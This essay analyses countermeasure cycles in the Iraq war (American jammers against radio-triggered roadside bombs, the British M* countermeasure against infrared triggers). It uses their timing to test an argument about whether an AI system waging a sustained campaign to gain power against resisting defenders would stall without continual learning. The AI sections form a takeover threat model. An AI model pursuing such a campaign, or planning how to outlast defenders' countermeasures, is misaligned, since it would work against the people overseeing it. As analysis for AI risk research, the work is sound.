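# Countermeasure cycles in the Iraq and Ukraine wars, and what their speed implies for an AI campaign

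## What a countermeasure cycle is, and why its speed matters for AI risk

In early 2006, bomb-makers in Iraq set off many of their roadside bombs by radio and kept changing the devices they used. The jammers on American vehicles blocked only the frequencies in their settings, so they could not stop the signal when the bomb-makers moved to a new frequency. Engineers in the United States worked out new settings, and the military e-mailed them to units across Iraq. This took weeks, and by then the bomb-makers were using other frequencies.

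Atkinson described this routine in *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (2007), at the end of a Washington Post series on improvised explosive devices (IEDs). These are homemade bombs, which in Iraq were usually placed on or beside a road. Insurgents carried out more than 81,000 IED attacks between the American-led invasion of March 2003 and September 2007, and the bombs caused nearly two-thirds of American combat deaths. Atkinson's introduction to the series, *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (2007), describes the struggle against them as "a relentless cycle of measure, countermeasure and counter-countermeasure".

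In a countermeasure cycle, one side fields something new, the opponent finds an answer, and the first side replaces or changes what it had. Such cycles are much older than the Iraq war. *Electronic and Information Warfare*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives examples from radar in the Second World War. Late in that war, Allied aircraft were dropping 2,000 tons of foil strips a day to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The main answer to foil is radar that measures speed, which can distinguish a moving aircraft from strips that come to rest in the air almost at once. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the cycles there have involved drones. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general writing for the Lowy Institute, described Russian drones that no jammer could stop because their pilots steered them through a fibre-optic cable.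 Ukrainian units used cheap interceptor drones against them, and Russian crews responded by flying higher and repainting their drones.

Two intervals describe the pace of a cycle. Time to counter runs from the first use of a weapon or tactic to a response that sharply reduces its effect. Time to replace runs from that response until the first side fields something that works again. In the Iraqi round, the time to counter a new frequency was some weeks, because the Americans needed that long to get new settings into their jammers. The time to replace was close to zero, because the bomb-makers were already using other frequencies when the settings arrived. If the jammer is instead treated as the new weapon, the bomb-makers' change of frequency was the counter.

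The time to counter a weapon (C) and the time to replace it (R) together determine how much of the time a side has a working weapon. Suppose a weapon works fully until the opponent counters it, then not at all until its replacement arrives. The side then has a working weapon C/(C + R) of the time. If C is six weeks and R is two, the share is 75 percent. If R grows to 18 weeks, it falls to 25 percent. Real counters are rarely so complete, but the example shows why one figure for "speed" is not enough. A side can remain dangerous even if the opponent counters each of its weapons within weeks, provided each replacement takes less time to arrive than the opponent takes to counter it.

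### What "adaptation speed" can mean

A retired lieutenant colonel who had worked for the Pentagon's task force on roadside bombs told Atkinson (2007) that the enemy "can change in hours, or days", and that the American side had to manage it "at least in weeks". The two figures probably measure different things, so they don't establish that the insurgents adapted ten or so times faster. An insurgent cell had perhaps five to ten members and could adapt within a day by putting a different part into its next bomb. Iraq had at least 160 such cells, by one Pentagon official's count, and the first figure probably doesn't include the time a good idea took to spread through all of them. The American figure was a target for an army with thousands of jammers on its vehicles.

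"Adaptation" can mean having an idea, building a working prototype, equipping one unit or equipping the whole force. The history of the Duke, the jammer the US Army chose to replace a mix of earlier models, shows how much time can pass between these stages. The dates are from Atkinson.

| Stage | Event | Date | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | The Army tells industry that it intends to buy one common jammer | December 2004 | 0 |
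| Prototype | A prototype has had its first tests, which a senior congressional aide finds unconvincing | By January 2005 | About 1 |
| Contract | The Army signs with the manufacturer | June 2005 | 6 |
| Finished product | The manufacturer completes the first Duke | November 2005 | 11 |
| First units | The first Dukes deploy overseas | February 2006 | 14 |
| Wide issue | 13,000 Dukes have arrived | Mid-2007 | About 31 |

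One could credit the Army with adapting in a month or fault it for taking two and a half years. Even the date of first deployment makes the Duke jammer seem useful earlier than it was. The Duke performed so badly in Iraq's crowded airwaves that by late spring 2006 officials were considering scrapping it. It became valued only after Navy electronic warfare specialists joined Army and Marine units to help adjust the jammers.

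Other timelines from the same war are much shorter because they stop at an earlier stage or concern a smaller change. One Army colonel got 13 prototypes of a different jammer from a New Mexico firm in six weeks, for $350,000. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2005), a short item on a military-affairs website, reported that engineers had quickly updated an existing jammer for new frequencies, but that bureaucracy slowed the upgrades. New settings, which the military could send by e-mail, took weeks, while a new jammer took years.

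By the definitions above, the time to counter ends when a countermeasure sharply reduces the weapon's effect, not when someone has the idea or builds a prototype. That usually requires issuing the equipment widely to people who know how to use it. Accounts of the war are often less precise about which stage they mean. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2008) that insurgents "quickly adapt to countermeasures", but "quickly" could apply to any of the stages.

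### How jamming works

A radio receiver always picks up some noise along with the intended signal. This noise includes static from the atmosphere, stray emissions from other equipment and a faint hiss from the heat of the receiver's own circuits. The receiver can recover a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise. A jammer deliberately adds noise at the receiver, which is why the textbook *Introduction to Electronic Warfare Modeling and Simulation* states that "you always jam the receiver not the transmitter". When a drone is jammed, the pilot's control set keeps transmitting, but the drone's receiver can no longer make out the commands.

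Power and distance decide much of the contest. In open space the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter twice as far away arrives a quarter as strong. If both transmissions are on the same frequency and the antennas are alike, then at the receiver:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ transmitter's power) × (transmitter's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

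Suppose a pilot is one kilometre from a drone, a jammer is 100 metres from it, and both transmit with equal power. The jamming reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the pilot's signal, so the pilot would need 100 times the jammer's power to match it. If the jammer is beside the drone's target, its advantage grows as the drone approaches. Buildings and hills complicate this calculation, and they did so a great deal on the ground in Iraq. Anderson quotes the phrase "he with the most watts wins" as a summary of the Cold War version of this contest, in which each side expected to use large, dedicated jamming vehicles.

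Jamming disrupts a radio link only on the frequency to which the receiver is tuned. A jammer can concentrate its power on a few frequencies or spread it thinly over many, and radio designers exploit that choice. A frequency-hopping radio jumps between frequencies many times a second, in a sequence known only to the sender and the receiver. An opponent who cannot follow the jumps has to jam a large part of the band. *Electronic and Information Warfare* gives the example of a message of 100 bits per second spread over ten megahertz. Ignoring some losses, the jamming can be 100,000 times stronger than the signal before that link fails.

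The Americans in Iraq used two kinds of jammer. Active jammers transmitted all the time on frequencies chosen in advance. Reactive jammers scanned the airwaves and transmitted only when they detected a signal they were programmed to block. Both depended on a threat load (soldiers called it a loadset), the software settings that tell a jammer which signals to block and how. When a bomb-maker changed frequency, the jammer was undamaged but its threat load was out of date.

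### The argument about AI

An AI model in use today is in a somewhat similar position. It stores what it learned in training as a very large set of numbers, called weights. These are normally frozen, meaning that they stay unchanged while the model is in use. According to S&P Global (February 2026), most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights as they run. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account from about the same time, explains that praising a model during a chat has no effect on its weights. To change them, the developer has to train the model further, much as engineers in Maryland and New Jersey had to revise the threat loads. Developers therefore try to teach models skills before deployment. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which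 models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

A model with frozen weights can still adapt in a more limited way through in-context learning, which means adapting to information in its current input. A model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, for instance, can often use it correctly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia, because the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software saves notes and feeds them back in later.

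Continual learning means that an AI system gains lasting knowledge or skill from experience after its release. Writers disagree about whether saved notes qualify. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses the term only for changes to the model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also counts stored memory and instructions that the system revises for itself. The wider sense fits the question here better, because it matters in a long contest whether a skill lasts, and a skill can last in a file as well as in the weights.

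An AI campaign, in the sense that matters for AI risk, is a sustained effort by an AI system to gain power against people who notice and resist. One argument holds that such a campaign would fail without continual learning:

1. Today's AI models mostly run on frozen weights.
2. A long AI campaign would meet defenders who adapt to it.
3. As defenders adapt, the skills that the AI started with become useless.
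4. An AI with frozen weights cannot gain new skills to replace them.
5. So an AI that cannot learn on the job would stall.

In the terms used for Iraq, the AI's time to replace would be infinite, so it would have no working methods left once defenders countered the last one. If this argument is sound, gaining the ability to learn continually would make AI more dangerous as well as more useful. Otherwise, the lack of that ability offers no protection.

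The speed of the cycle matters because the argument applies only to a campaign that lasts long enough for defenders to find a countermeasure. If they need two years to blunt a method, a one-year campaign may never need a second method. If they need three weeks, and the AI replaces each method immediately, the same campaign uses up about 17 methods.

The wars in Iraq and Ukraine can test premise 3, or at least quantify it. In both long wars, each side worked hard to make the other's methods useless, and reporters and officials recorded enough dates to estimate how fast that happened. The wars have no bearing on premise 1, which concerns how companies build and run their models, and those companies could make it false. The wars also cannot settle premise 2, because both sides in Iraq knew they were at war, whereas an AI campaign might be short or go unnoticed until it was too late to adapt.

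Premise 4 depends on how much a model with fixed weights can achieve through in-context learning and saved notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues both sides. Large inputs and good note-keeping might be enough for any practical purpose, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. But in-context learning may only recombine ideas the model already has. The post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a frozen model, which has only its temporary internal activity to work with, cannot match what a learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps.

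It is also unclear what premise 3 means by a skill. In Iraq, a threat load went out of date within weeks, but the knowledge of radio that engineers used to write the next one stayed useful throughout the war. Similarly, bomb-makers could still pick a new frequency when an old one stopped working. Most of the surviving dates from these wars are for devices, settings and tactics, which may have become obsolete much faster than the skills behind them.

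## Radio-controlled bombs and jammers in Iraq, 2003 to 2007

American troops first encountered radio-controlled roadside bombs in Afghanistan in the late summer of 2002. US forces reported fewer than two dozen IEDs there that year, according to Atkinson, and only some had a radio trigger. These were much more sophisticated than the tripwire booby traps that troops usually saw. American engineers built a jammer called Acorn to stop one of the triggers.

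A radio trigger lets the bomber stand far from the explosion and from any soldiers who survive it. The parts are also cheap, easy to get and hard to trace, as Pesci explained in *Systems Engineering in Counter Radio-Controlled Improvised Explosive Device Electronic Warfare* (2012). Pesci managed jammer work for the Marine Corps at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

Acorn worked against a narrow range of triggers, so a bomb-maker could get round it by choosing a different one. Insurgents in Iraq had a wide choice of triggers from ordinary commercial technology, including television remote controls and garage-door openers (Nextgov, *The hidden killers*, 2007). Bomb-makers had different favourites, and a single convoy might drive through the territory of several cells. An engineer at one jammer firm told the trade magazine Microwave Journal (2008) that a device designed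 to defeat one kind of target would defeat only that kind. A jammer for Iraq had to cover many triggers at once and keep covering the old ones after a new one appeared.

The bomb-makers needed only enough skill to adapt devices sold in shops. A Navy spokesman told Microwave Journal that the main goal of the military's jammer programme was to stay ahead of the civilian telecommunications industry, "which is constantly improving products available to consumers". So the Americans had to keep up with the research of phone and electronics companies as well as with the insurgents.

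### Warlock Green and Warlock Red

Near the end of 2003 the US Army began ordering large numbers of jammers called Warlocks, mostly from a company named EDO. The Army could get them quickly because EDO adapted them from Shortstop, an electronic system for protecting troops against artillery. An executive at another jammer firm recalled that IEDs "really got on us in August of '03" and that industry was delivering systems in 2004. By that account, it took between five and 16 months to go from recognising the problem to equipping the first units with an adapted design. The Duke jammer took 14 months to reach its first units.

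Warlock Green picked up a trigger signal, altered it and rebroadcast it, so that the bomb's receiver got a corrupted command. The delay did not matter against a fairly complex device, but a very simple one could set off the bomb before the altered signal arrived. Bombers could therefore make an advanced jammer less effective by switching to cruder equipment. The Army added Warlock Red to cover the simple devices that Warlock Green was too slow to stop.

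Using two jammers to cover two kinds of trigger was clumsy. The early Warlocks were so bulky that one filled the passenger seat of a Humvee, which left the driver to operate it while driving. The pair also protected a vehicle only against the signals in their settings, so a bomb-maker could get past them by finding a frequency outside both.

The military knowingly accepted stopgaps like these. In August 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told subordinates that he would take any new device or technique with a better than even chance of success. Atkinson reports that people called this "the 51 percent solution". The policy shortened the wait for new equipment by moving much of the testing to Iraq, but it also helped bring in many incompatible devices. Besides the Warlocks, coalition forces used the Navy's Ironwood and a jammer from the Army's White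 Sands range in New Mexico, and by early 2006 they were using 14 varieties. Each needed its own settings, spare parts and training.

### Active and reactive jammers

Most early jammers were active, meaning they transmitted constantly on every threatening channel at once, because nobody could know which trigger lay ahead. Engineers found active jammers easy to design and test. To test one, they placed a trigger's transmitter a fixed distance from its receiver, with a clear line of sight between them, and measured how far away the jammer could be and still break the link.

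An active jammer has to divide its power among the channels it jams, so its signal on each one weakens as the number of channels grows. Suppose a jammer has 50 watts of power and the bombers in its area use 50 channels. It can give each channel one watt. If the bombers spread to 100 channels, each gets half a watt, and the jammer protects a smaller area even though no one has found a way to beat it on any particular channel. This is roughly what happened in Iraq. According to Pesci, the performance of the early active jammers deteriorated as the number of triggers, frequency bands and communication methods rose.

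A reactive jammer can put all its power on the one channel where it detects a trigger. In the example above, that is 50 watts instead of one. Because received power falls with the square of distance, 50 times the power can jam that channel from about seven times as far away.

Reactive jammers had difficulties that active ones did not. They had to detect a signal, recognise it and respond before the command got through, from a vehicle moving towards the bomb. An official at the Syracuse company that made the Duke told Microwave Journal how little time this left at 50 miles an hour, or about 22 metres a second. Recognising the signal was also hard in cities, where phones and radios produced many harmless ones. A reactive jammer would not respond to a trigger missing from its threat load, whereas a jammer transmitting noise across a wide band might block it by accident.

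The Army chose a reactive jammer, the Duke, while the Marine Corps chose an active one, the Chameleon. Bombers could weaken the Chameleon's protection by using more channels than it had power to cover. To get past the Duke, they needed a signal that was not in its threat load.

The CREW Vehicle Receiver/Jammer (CVRJ) was the last important jammer in this race. CREW is the military's abbreviation for electronic warfare against radio-controlled IEDs. EDO, which made the Warlocks, won the CVRJ contracts in 2007, according to Defense Industry Daily's *JCREW*. Engineers could reprogram the CVRJ for new threats, so a new trigger would usually require new software rather than another jammer in the vehicle. Bomb makers therefore gained less by changing frequency than they had against Acorn or the Warlocks, but they could still evade the jammer by using triggers that didn't rely on radio.

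The Pentagon started work on the CVRJ's successors before it knew how well the CVRJ would perform. At the end of 2007 it gave four companies contracts to develop the next versions, which it described as a bridge to a later one, and in February 2008 it asked industry for ideas for that later version. New jammers took years to develop, but by then several generations were in progress at once, so the interval between one jammer and the next could be much shorter than the time it took to develop either.

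### One settings update in 2006

In early spring 2006, American forces in Baghdad tracked the bombers' frequencies in a file known as the Mother of All Spreadsheets, which Atkinson called perhaps the most important document in the city. When the Americans learned that a cell had switched to a new frequency, an Army intelligence officer added it to the spreadsheet. A Navy electrical engineer then checked which of the 14 varieties of jammer could already block it, and engineers in the United States had to write new loadsets to fill any gaps.

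Atkinson describes both the intelligence officer and the engineer as overworked. A bomb-maker could move to a new frequency by changing one component, but each new frequency meant up to 14 comparisons, and each gap could require a separate piece of engineering.

Each round took weeks because of the time needed to find out about the change, analyse it and get the finished loadset into the vehicles. Faster communications would hardly have shortened this, since the loadsets already went to Iraq by e-mail.

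A loadset that arrived too late to stop the cell that prompted it could still protect a convoy in another province, because cells elsewhere might adopt a frequency months after it first appeared. A cell that had bought or built a supply of one trigger would also want to use it up. But because updates took weeks to arrive, some cells were always using something that the jammers did not yet cover.

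### What six weeks of engineering involved

The best-documented interval in the race is the time the Johns Hopkins laboratory took to develop a threat load. By Pesci's account this was no more than six weeks, though the same article elsewhere gives the limit as six to eight. The laboratory's full engineering process took 12 to 16 weeks. Early in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the laboratory sometimes had as little as four weeks.

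Work began with a formal request to change the threat load. The reason could be a new wireless product, a shortcoming in an existing jammer or a "find", such as an unexploded bomb or a cache of weapons. The engineers then went through these steps, many of which overlapped:

1. They analysed the trigger and the jammers that would have to stop it, and checked whether existing techniques could do the job.
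2. They studied how best to interfere with the trigger's radio link, and wrote several candidate threat loads.
3. They tried these in the laboratory and then outdoors, with the actual jammers and with both real and simulated triggers.
4. They chose the most effective version, and the military tested it at a government site.
5. They delivered it with a recommendation on whether to use it, a list of the risks and a report on the engineering.

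The threat load had to counter dozens of devices. A change that stopped the latest trigger but made the jammer less effective against an older one could have killed people, which is a good reason not to send out the first version that worked in a bench test.

The laboratory saved time mainly on paperwork and waiting. Engineers held reviews informally or by teleconference, and kept working while reviews were open. Pesci says that quality did not suffer, but he gives no test results to show it, and he was describing his own team's work. He admits that the work depended on experienced people who knew both the equipment and the shortened process.

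Even if reliable, the six-week figure would exclude the time needed to discover a new trigger and install the countermeasure. Someone had to discover the trigger before anyone could request a change, and a trigger that always worked was destroyed in the explosion along with the evidence. After delivery, Marine Corps representatives installed the new threat load vehicle by vehicle, depending on need, location and availability. If discovery and installation each took three weeks, cutting the engineering from 12 weeks to six would have reduced the total from 18 weeks to 12, a saving of one-third rather than one-half.

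A laboratory with enough staff can work on several threat loads at once, so even if each takes six weeks, it can deliver one every week or two. This helps it keep up with the number of new triggers, but bombers can still use each new trigger unjammed for at least six weeks.

An unnamed source gave Microwave Journal a looser estimate of American speed, saying that the enemy "could shift tactics and techniques in weeks, where it took us months to adjust". The source was probably referring to equipment and training, since new jammer settings took only weeks.

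One reason the bombers were faster is that they often had the next trigger already. When the Americans eliminated one radio option, another executive said, the enemy "can just go to his closet and pull out another trigger mechanism". On that account, much of what looks like rapid learning was a switch to a device the bomb-makers already knew how to use. The argument about AI assumes instead that countermeasures force the other side to gain new skills. Nobody seems to have counted how many kinds of trigger the bomb-makers had in reserve, so it is unclear how long they could have carried on without learning anything new.

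### Jammers that blocked friendly radios

Some of the jammers' limits had nothing to do with the insurgents. A jammer that fills the airwaves with noise also interferes with the radios of the soldiers it is protecting. One of Microwave Journal's sources said that as late as 2005 the Army lacked the expertise to use the equipment it was receiving. Soldiers often jammed their own communications, or left the jammer off to avoid doing so. The official from the Duke's manufacturer said, "We went through a period where soldiers didn't want to use any system."

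Soldiers had some reason to favor their radios over the jammers. They could see the value of a radio on every trip, because they used it to get help and learn where the danger was. When a jammer worked, the bomb did not go off, and the crew might never know it had been there. The soldiers also had little reason to trust machines that arrived suddenly and without much explanation. Engineers later wanted to add a display that would show a crew when the jammer had detected or stopped a bomb.

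At first the Army had almost no training or maintenance for jammers, and no instruments to check whether a vehicle's antennas left gaps in coverage. One unit parked two vehicles side by side and used their antenna masts as football goalposts. An industry source described the early approach as "throwing boxes out there and telling soldiers to turn them on". By 2008 the Army was giving soldiers basic training in electronic warfare.

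Most of these stories come from companies that sold jammers, which have an interest in blaming the users. But the Duke's history is consistent with them, since the Army valued it only after specialists came to adjust it. A threat load that reached Iraq after six weeks did not help a crew that had switched off its jammer. For those soldiers, the time to counter included the time needed to persuade and train them, which must have been longer than six weeks in many units.

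### Back on the wire

The Americans wanted the jammers to push the bombers "back on the wire", to bombs set off through a cable, so the jammers were worth having even if they did not stop every radio-controlled bomb. No jammer can stop a command-wire bomb, but these bombs worked less well for the bombers. Somebody had to lay the wire, soldiers might see it, and it led to the person at the other end, who could be no farther away than the wire was long. In 2008 an executive at a jammer firm estimated that soldiers found 70 to 80 percent of all IEDs with the naked eye.

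By that standard, the strategy succeeded. In early 2006, radio-controlled bombs made up 70 percent of IEDs in some areas of Iraq. About 18 months later, according to Atkinson, they made up only 10 percent nationwide, and command-wire bombs had risen to 40 percent. The rest included bombs with pressure or infrared triggers, which the jammers could not stop either.

The 70 percent figure covers only certain areas in early 2006, while the 10 percent figure covers all of Iraq. Those areas were presumably singled out because radio-controlled bombs were most common there. If they had half of Iraq's bombs, and the radio-controlled share elsewhere was 20 percent, the national share in early 2006 would have been 45 percent, and the fall to 10 percent would be 35 percentage points, not 60.

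Radio-controlled bombs could have become a smaller share of attacks simply because the bombers made more bombs of other kinds, but the attack totals suggest that their number also fell. Of the more than 81,000 IED attacks up to September 2007, 25,000 took place in 2007, or almost 2,800 a month. One-tenth of that is about 280 radio-controlled bombs a month. From March 2003 to the end of 2006 there were about 56,000 attacks, an average of some 1,240 a month. If attacks in early 2006 ran at that average, the number of radio-controlled bombs has fallen since then unless they made up no more than about 22 percent of the total. A share that low is hard to reconcile with 70 percent in some areas, unless those areas were small. Attacks had also been increasing, so the monthly total in early 2006 was probably above the average, which makes a fall still more likely.

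So the bombers very probably used fewer radio-controlled bombs in absolute terms, and the jammers are the obvious reason. The dates fit, since the Army issued the Duke widely between early 2006 and mid-2007. The CVRJ cannot have contributed much, because EDO was still waiting for the main contracts in April 2007, only about five months before the radio-controlled share stood at 10 percent.

The time it took to counter the radio-controlled bomb depends on whether we measure individual frequencies or radio triggers as a class. Individual frequencies remained useful for weeks, while radio triggers as a class lasted three to four years, from 2003 until some time in 2006 or 2007, before insurgents stopped using most of them. The insurgents switched to command wire almost immediately because it was an older, simpler method they already knew. They gave up some safety and convenience but did not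 have to pause their bombing to find a replacement.

### Did the jammers win?

Atkinson concluded in 2007 that the threat from roadside bombs had barely diminished, and the attack counts support him. IED attacks were approaching an average of 15 a day in mid-2004 and averaged about 90 a day in the first nine months of 2007. If command-wire bombs made up 40 percent of the 2007 attacks, there were more than 35 of them a day, over twice the number of IED attacks of every kind three years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Weapon of Choice (Updated)* (2007), published when Atkinson's series appeared, quotes Michael Goldfarb of the Weekly Standard, who concluded that the search for a technological solution had largely failed and that only attacking the bomb-makers would work.

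A different account appeared four years later. In *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, Shachtman (2011) wrote that the jammers, after several upgrades, "eventually robbed the Iraq insurgency of its most potent weapon, the remote-controlled bomb". In a radio interview described in WBEZ's *U.S. Military Searches For A Device To Stop IEDs*, he said that the jammers took about four years to work, and that once they did, the number of soldiers hurt fell from 1,000 a month to a dozen.

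Atkinson counted attacks with every kind of bomb, while Shachtman's first statement concerns only radio-controlled ones, so both can be right. Shachtman's claim about injuries is much weaker. He gave no dates for the two figures, and American troop numbers in Iraq fell a great deal between 2007 and 2011, which would have reduced injuries even if the bombs had stayed just as dangerous. His access also came through ITT, which made most of the jammers and had bought EDO in late 2007. ITT invited him to its laboratory as it was preparing to test a new product. The company had good reason to present the jammers as decisive, though that doesn't make the account false.

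IEDs killed 92 American troops in Iraq in May 2007 and 11 in May 2008, a decrease of 88 percent. Microwave Journal lists the reasons Pentagon officials gave: about 7,000 new armoured vehicles that could withstand much larger explosions than a Humvee, more help from Iraqis, better intelligence and surveillance, and better training in spotting bombs. The magazine added jammers because it thought people were overlooking them.

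Jammers are unlikely to have been the main cause of that drop. By the autumn of 2007 only about one bomb in ten had a radio trigger, so even if jammers had stopped all of these from then on, the Americans would still have faced the other nine-tenths. Radio-controlled bombs may have been deadlier than the rest, so they could have caused more than 10 percent of deaths, but their share would have to have been far higher for jamming to explain most of an 88 percent drop. Armour and intelligence, unlike jammers, worked against bombs with any trigger.

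A defender of the jammers could fairly reply that this measures only the last step. If the Americans had switched off their jammers in 2008, the bombers would presumably have gone back to radio, and some of the people saved by armour and intelligence would have died. The jammers kept an effective weapon out of use. That benefit does not show up as a fall in any particular month, and it lasts only as long as someone keeps the threat loads current.

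Afghanistan offers a rough comparison because American forces used the same family of jammers there. *Warfighter Support* (2009), October testimony to Congress from GAO, the US government's audit office, noted that IED use had begun to decline in Iraq while incidents in Afghanistan had risen significantly. Jammers may well have worked against radio triggers in both countries, but they evidently did not determine whether insurgents kept using bombs.

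The Pentagon's counter-IED organisation grew from a small Army task force in 2003 to about 3,000 people, spending more than $4 billion a year on jammers, training and efforts against the networks behind the bombs. In November 2008 a House subcommittee reviewed the organisation's measures of success and found that nobody could show which programmes were effective, or how effective they were (*House Questions Joint IED Success Claims*, 2008). Too many things had changed at once, and the military had not set out to separate their effects. Researchers later did somewhat better by applying statistics to the attack records.

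By Shachtman's figures, the Pentagon bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion, or about $340,000 each. A bomb-disposal officer argued in War on the Rocks that such countermeasures improved a soldier's odds in any single encounter with a bomb. Over the whole war, however, they became more expensive for the Americans while the bombs became cheaper, and the bomb-makers kept the initiative.

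## Infrared triggers, buried bombs and armour in Iraq, 2004 to 2007

As American jammers made radio triggers less useful, many bombers went back to command wire. Some in southern Iraq, where British troops were in charge, took up passive infrared triggers. These have a sensor, like the one that turns on a porch light, that reacts to the heat of whatever passes in front of it. The target's own vehicle sets off the bomb, so there is no radio command to jam.

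The bombers combined this trigger with the explosively formed projectile (EFP), a charge that fires a slug of metal fast enough to pierce armour. The British therefore needed separate countermeasures for the trigger and the projectile.

The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, traced their search for both. *Military Equipment (Post‑Conflict)*, a section of its report, quotes minutes, letters and intelligence reports written at the time, so its dates are more reliable than most of those for the American jammers, which come largely from interviews. The Ministry of Defence withheld some technical details, including the name of the countermeasure to infrared triggers. The Inquiry calls this countermeasure M*.

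### A forecast that came true

In May 2004 bombers in the town of al-Amara attacked a British Warrior, a tracked armoured vehicle, with the first explosively formed penetrator (EFP) used in Iraq. Troops found another in Baghdad that July. British intelligence linked both designs to Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, and saw signs that Iran had helped to make them.

On 1 October 2004 the Defence Intelligence Staff circulated two reports on Iraqi bombs. One described a small but growing number of command-wire attacks as a "concerted attempt" to get round British jammers. The other predicted that technology used by Hizballah and similar groups would appear in Iraq within 12 months, and gave the example of triggers that combined radio with passive infrared.

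Just under eight months later, on 29 May 2005, an infrared-triggered EFP killed Lance Corporal Alan Brackenbury in a Land Rover south of al-Amara, the first such attack in the British sector. The table gives the main dates from *Military Equipment (Post‑Conflict)*.

| Date | Event | Weeks from first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2004 | Defence intelligence predicts infrared triggers within 12 months | −34 |
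| 29 May 2005 | First infrared-triggered attack in the British sector | 0 |
| 8 June 2005 | The head of the armed forces orders a paper on possible answers | 1 |
| 27 July 2005 | Countermeasures still work only at very short range | 8 |
| 26 August 2005 | Work on M* is at an "advanced stage", and officials expect it around October | 13 |
| 2 October 2005 | The first two M* units reach Iraq | 18 |
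| 14 November 2005 | The Army's senior board hears that two sets are on trial in Iraq | 24 |

M* arrived a year and a day after the forecast. In the meantime the new weapon had spread. On 3 August, nine weeks after the first attack, Major General James Dutton, the British commander in the south, reported that his jammers could not defend against it and that bombers were using it across his whole sector and farther north.

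According to the Inquiry, a senior officer gave a harsher verdict that June, telling the Chiefs of Staff that the existing British capability was "largely ineffective". The title of the officer's paper refers to command-wire bombs, not infrared triggers. The British had no good answer to either type of bomb because their main defence worked against radio triggers.

### Where the time went

Failure to foresee infrared triggers could have delayed the countermeasure, as could designing it, buying it or issuing it to the troops.

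The Iraq Inquiry lists three assessments from the autumn of 2003 in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee clearly indicated that the roadside bomb threat would grow and keep evolving rapidly. Sir Kevin Tebbit, then the ministry's top civil servant, nevertheless told the Inquiry that the threat had evolved "in a way we hadn't anticipated". The people in charge of equipment don't seem to have acted on the committee's forecast. In the Inquiry's chronology, the first order to study technical answers came ten days after Brackenbury's death.

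The forecast could have saved time, for instance by letting the ministry get a team and a test range ready, but probably not the whole 18 weeks. Intelligence staffs describe many possible threats, and the ministry could not have built a countermeasure to each. Even if engineers had known that infrared triggers were likely, they would not have known exactly what they had to defeat. After the first EFP attack, the brigadier responsible for armoured vehicle requirements advised that nobody could consider changes to the vehicles until experts had examined an example of the weapon. An official blamed delays to an earlier British jammer largely on a lack of technical intelligence from Iraq.

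Design seems to have taken most of those weeks. Eight weeks after the first attack, the engineers had something that worked only at very short range, and after 13 weeks they were nearly done.

Buying M* was quick. Officials recommended it to the Defence Secretary on 26 August, at an estimated cost of £35 million, and he agreed four days later. The first units were in Iraq 33 days after that. The Treasury took 11 days to agree to his request for £30 million to begin issuing M* more widely.

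Issue to troops is the hardest stage to put a date on. Two sets could protect very few patrols, and the Army was still describing them as a trial six weeks after they arrived. In an earlier British case, a roadside bomb killed Fusilier Gordon Gentle in Basra on 28 June 2004. A military board of inquiry found serious delays in fitting the newest jammers to vehicles. It concluded that one of these jammers would have stopped the bomb, though it could not prove this conclusively.

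### What the countermeasure achieved

The head of the Army visited Iraq about a week after the first M* units arrived, which was very early to judge them, and reported that the project was "delivering an effective interim technical countermeasure". In April 2006 the ministry still wrote only, in a review of lessons from the war, that M* "should deliver" one. The following month an infrared-triggered EFP killed two soldiers in Snatch Land Rovers, the lightly armoured vehicles that the British used for much of their patrolling.

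The attack figures do not show how well M* worked. Defence intelligence counted 83 EFP incidents in the British sector between May 2005 and early August 2006. The monthly count peaked at 12 in April 2006, six months after M* arrived. But the figures cover EFPs with any trigger, and the supply of EFPs in Iraq grew four- to fivefold that spring, so M* could have stopped many infrared bombs even as the total rose. In July 2006 a senior visitor found that troops were very confident in their electronic countermeasures when combined with the new patrol drills.

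The time to counter the infrared trigger was therefore at least 18 weeks, and possibly much longer.

Tactics changed faster. On 16 July 2005 an EFP killed three soldiers in a Snatch near al-Amara, and within 11 days British troops in the area were patrolling in Warriors. Commanders later required Warriors to lead convoys into Basra and moved more people by helicopter. These measures probably saved lives, but they slowed the troops' main work of training and reforming the Iraqi police and army. "If troops are doing force protection, they cannot be doing SSR [security sector reform]," Dutton wrote. British police advisers sometimes waited two or three days at Basra airport for transport.

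In November 2005 another visiting general reported that attacks in the south had become less frequent, but that infrared-triggered bombs were killing more than one coalition soldier per attack. By then the bombs were also affecting every journey, even on routes where there were none, an effect that a count of explosions or deaths would miss.

The official who recommended M* had warned that the infrared trigger was a response to British jammers, and that the bombers would probably adapt again. They seem to have done so, since a ministry document from July 2006 described EFPs as having "constantly changing initiation methods". The document did not date the changes, so it is unknown how long the bombers took to replace the infrared trigger.

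In October 2005 defence intelligence judged that Iraqi insurgents had, in under three years, far exceeded the bomb-making expertise that the Irish Republican Army had reached in about 30. It attributed this largely to the technical influence of foreign fighters. That influence also helps to explain how analysts could make the 2004 forecast, since they could look at what Hizballah already used. They would have had much more trouble predicting a device that nobody had yet built.

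This evidence supports both sides of the argument about AI. The bombers around al-Amara gained a skill during the war that they had probably lacked at the start, which supports the claim that a long contest demands new skills. But the skill already existed elsewhere. An AI model that had learned a wide enough range of methods in training to include this one would not have had to acquire it later, though it would still have struggled once defenders had countered everything it knew.

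### Bombs under the road

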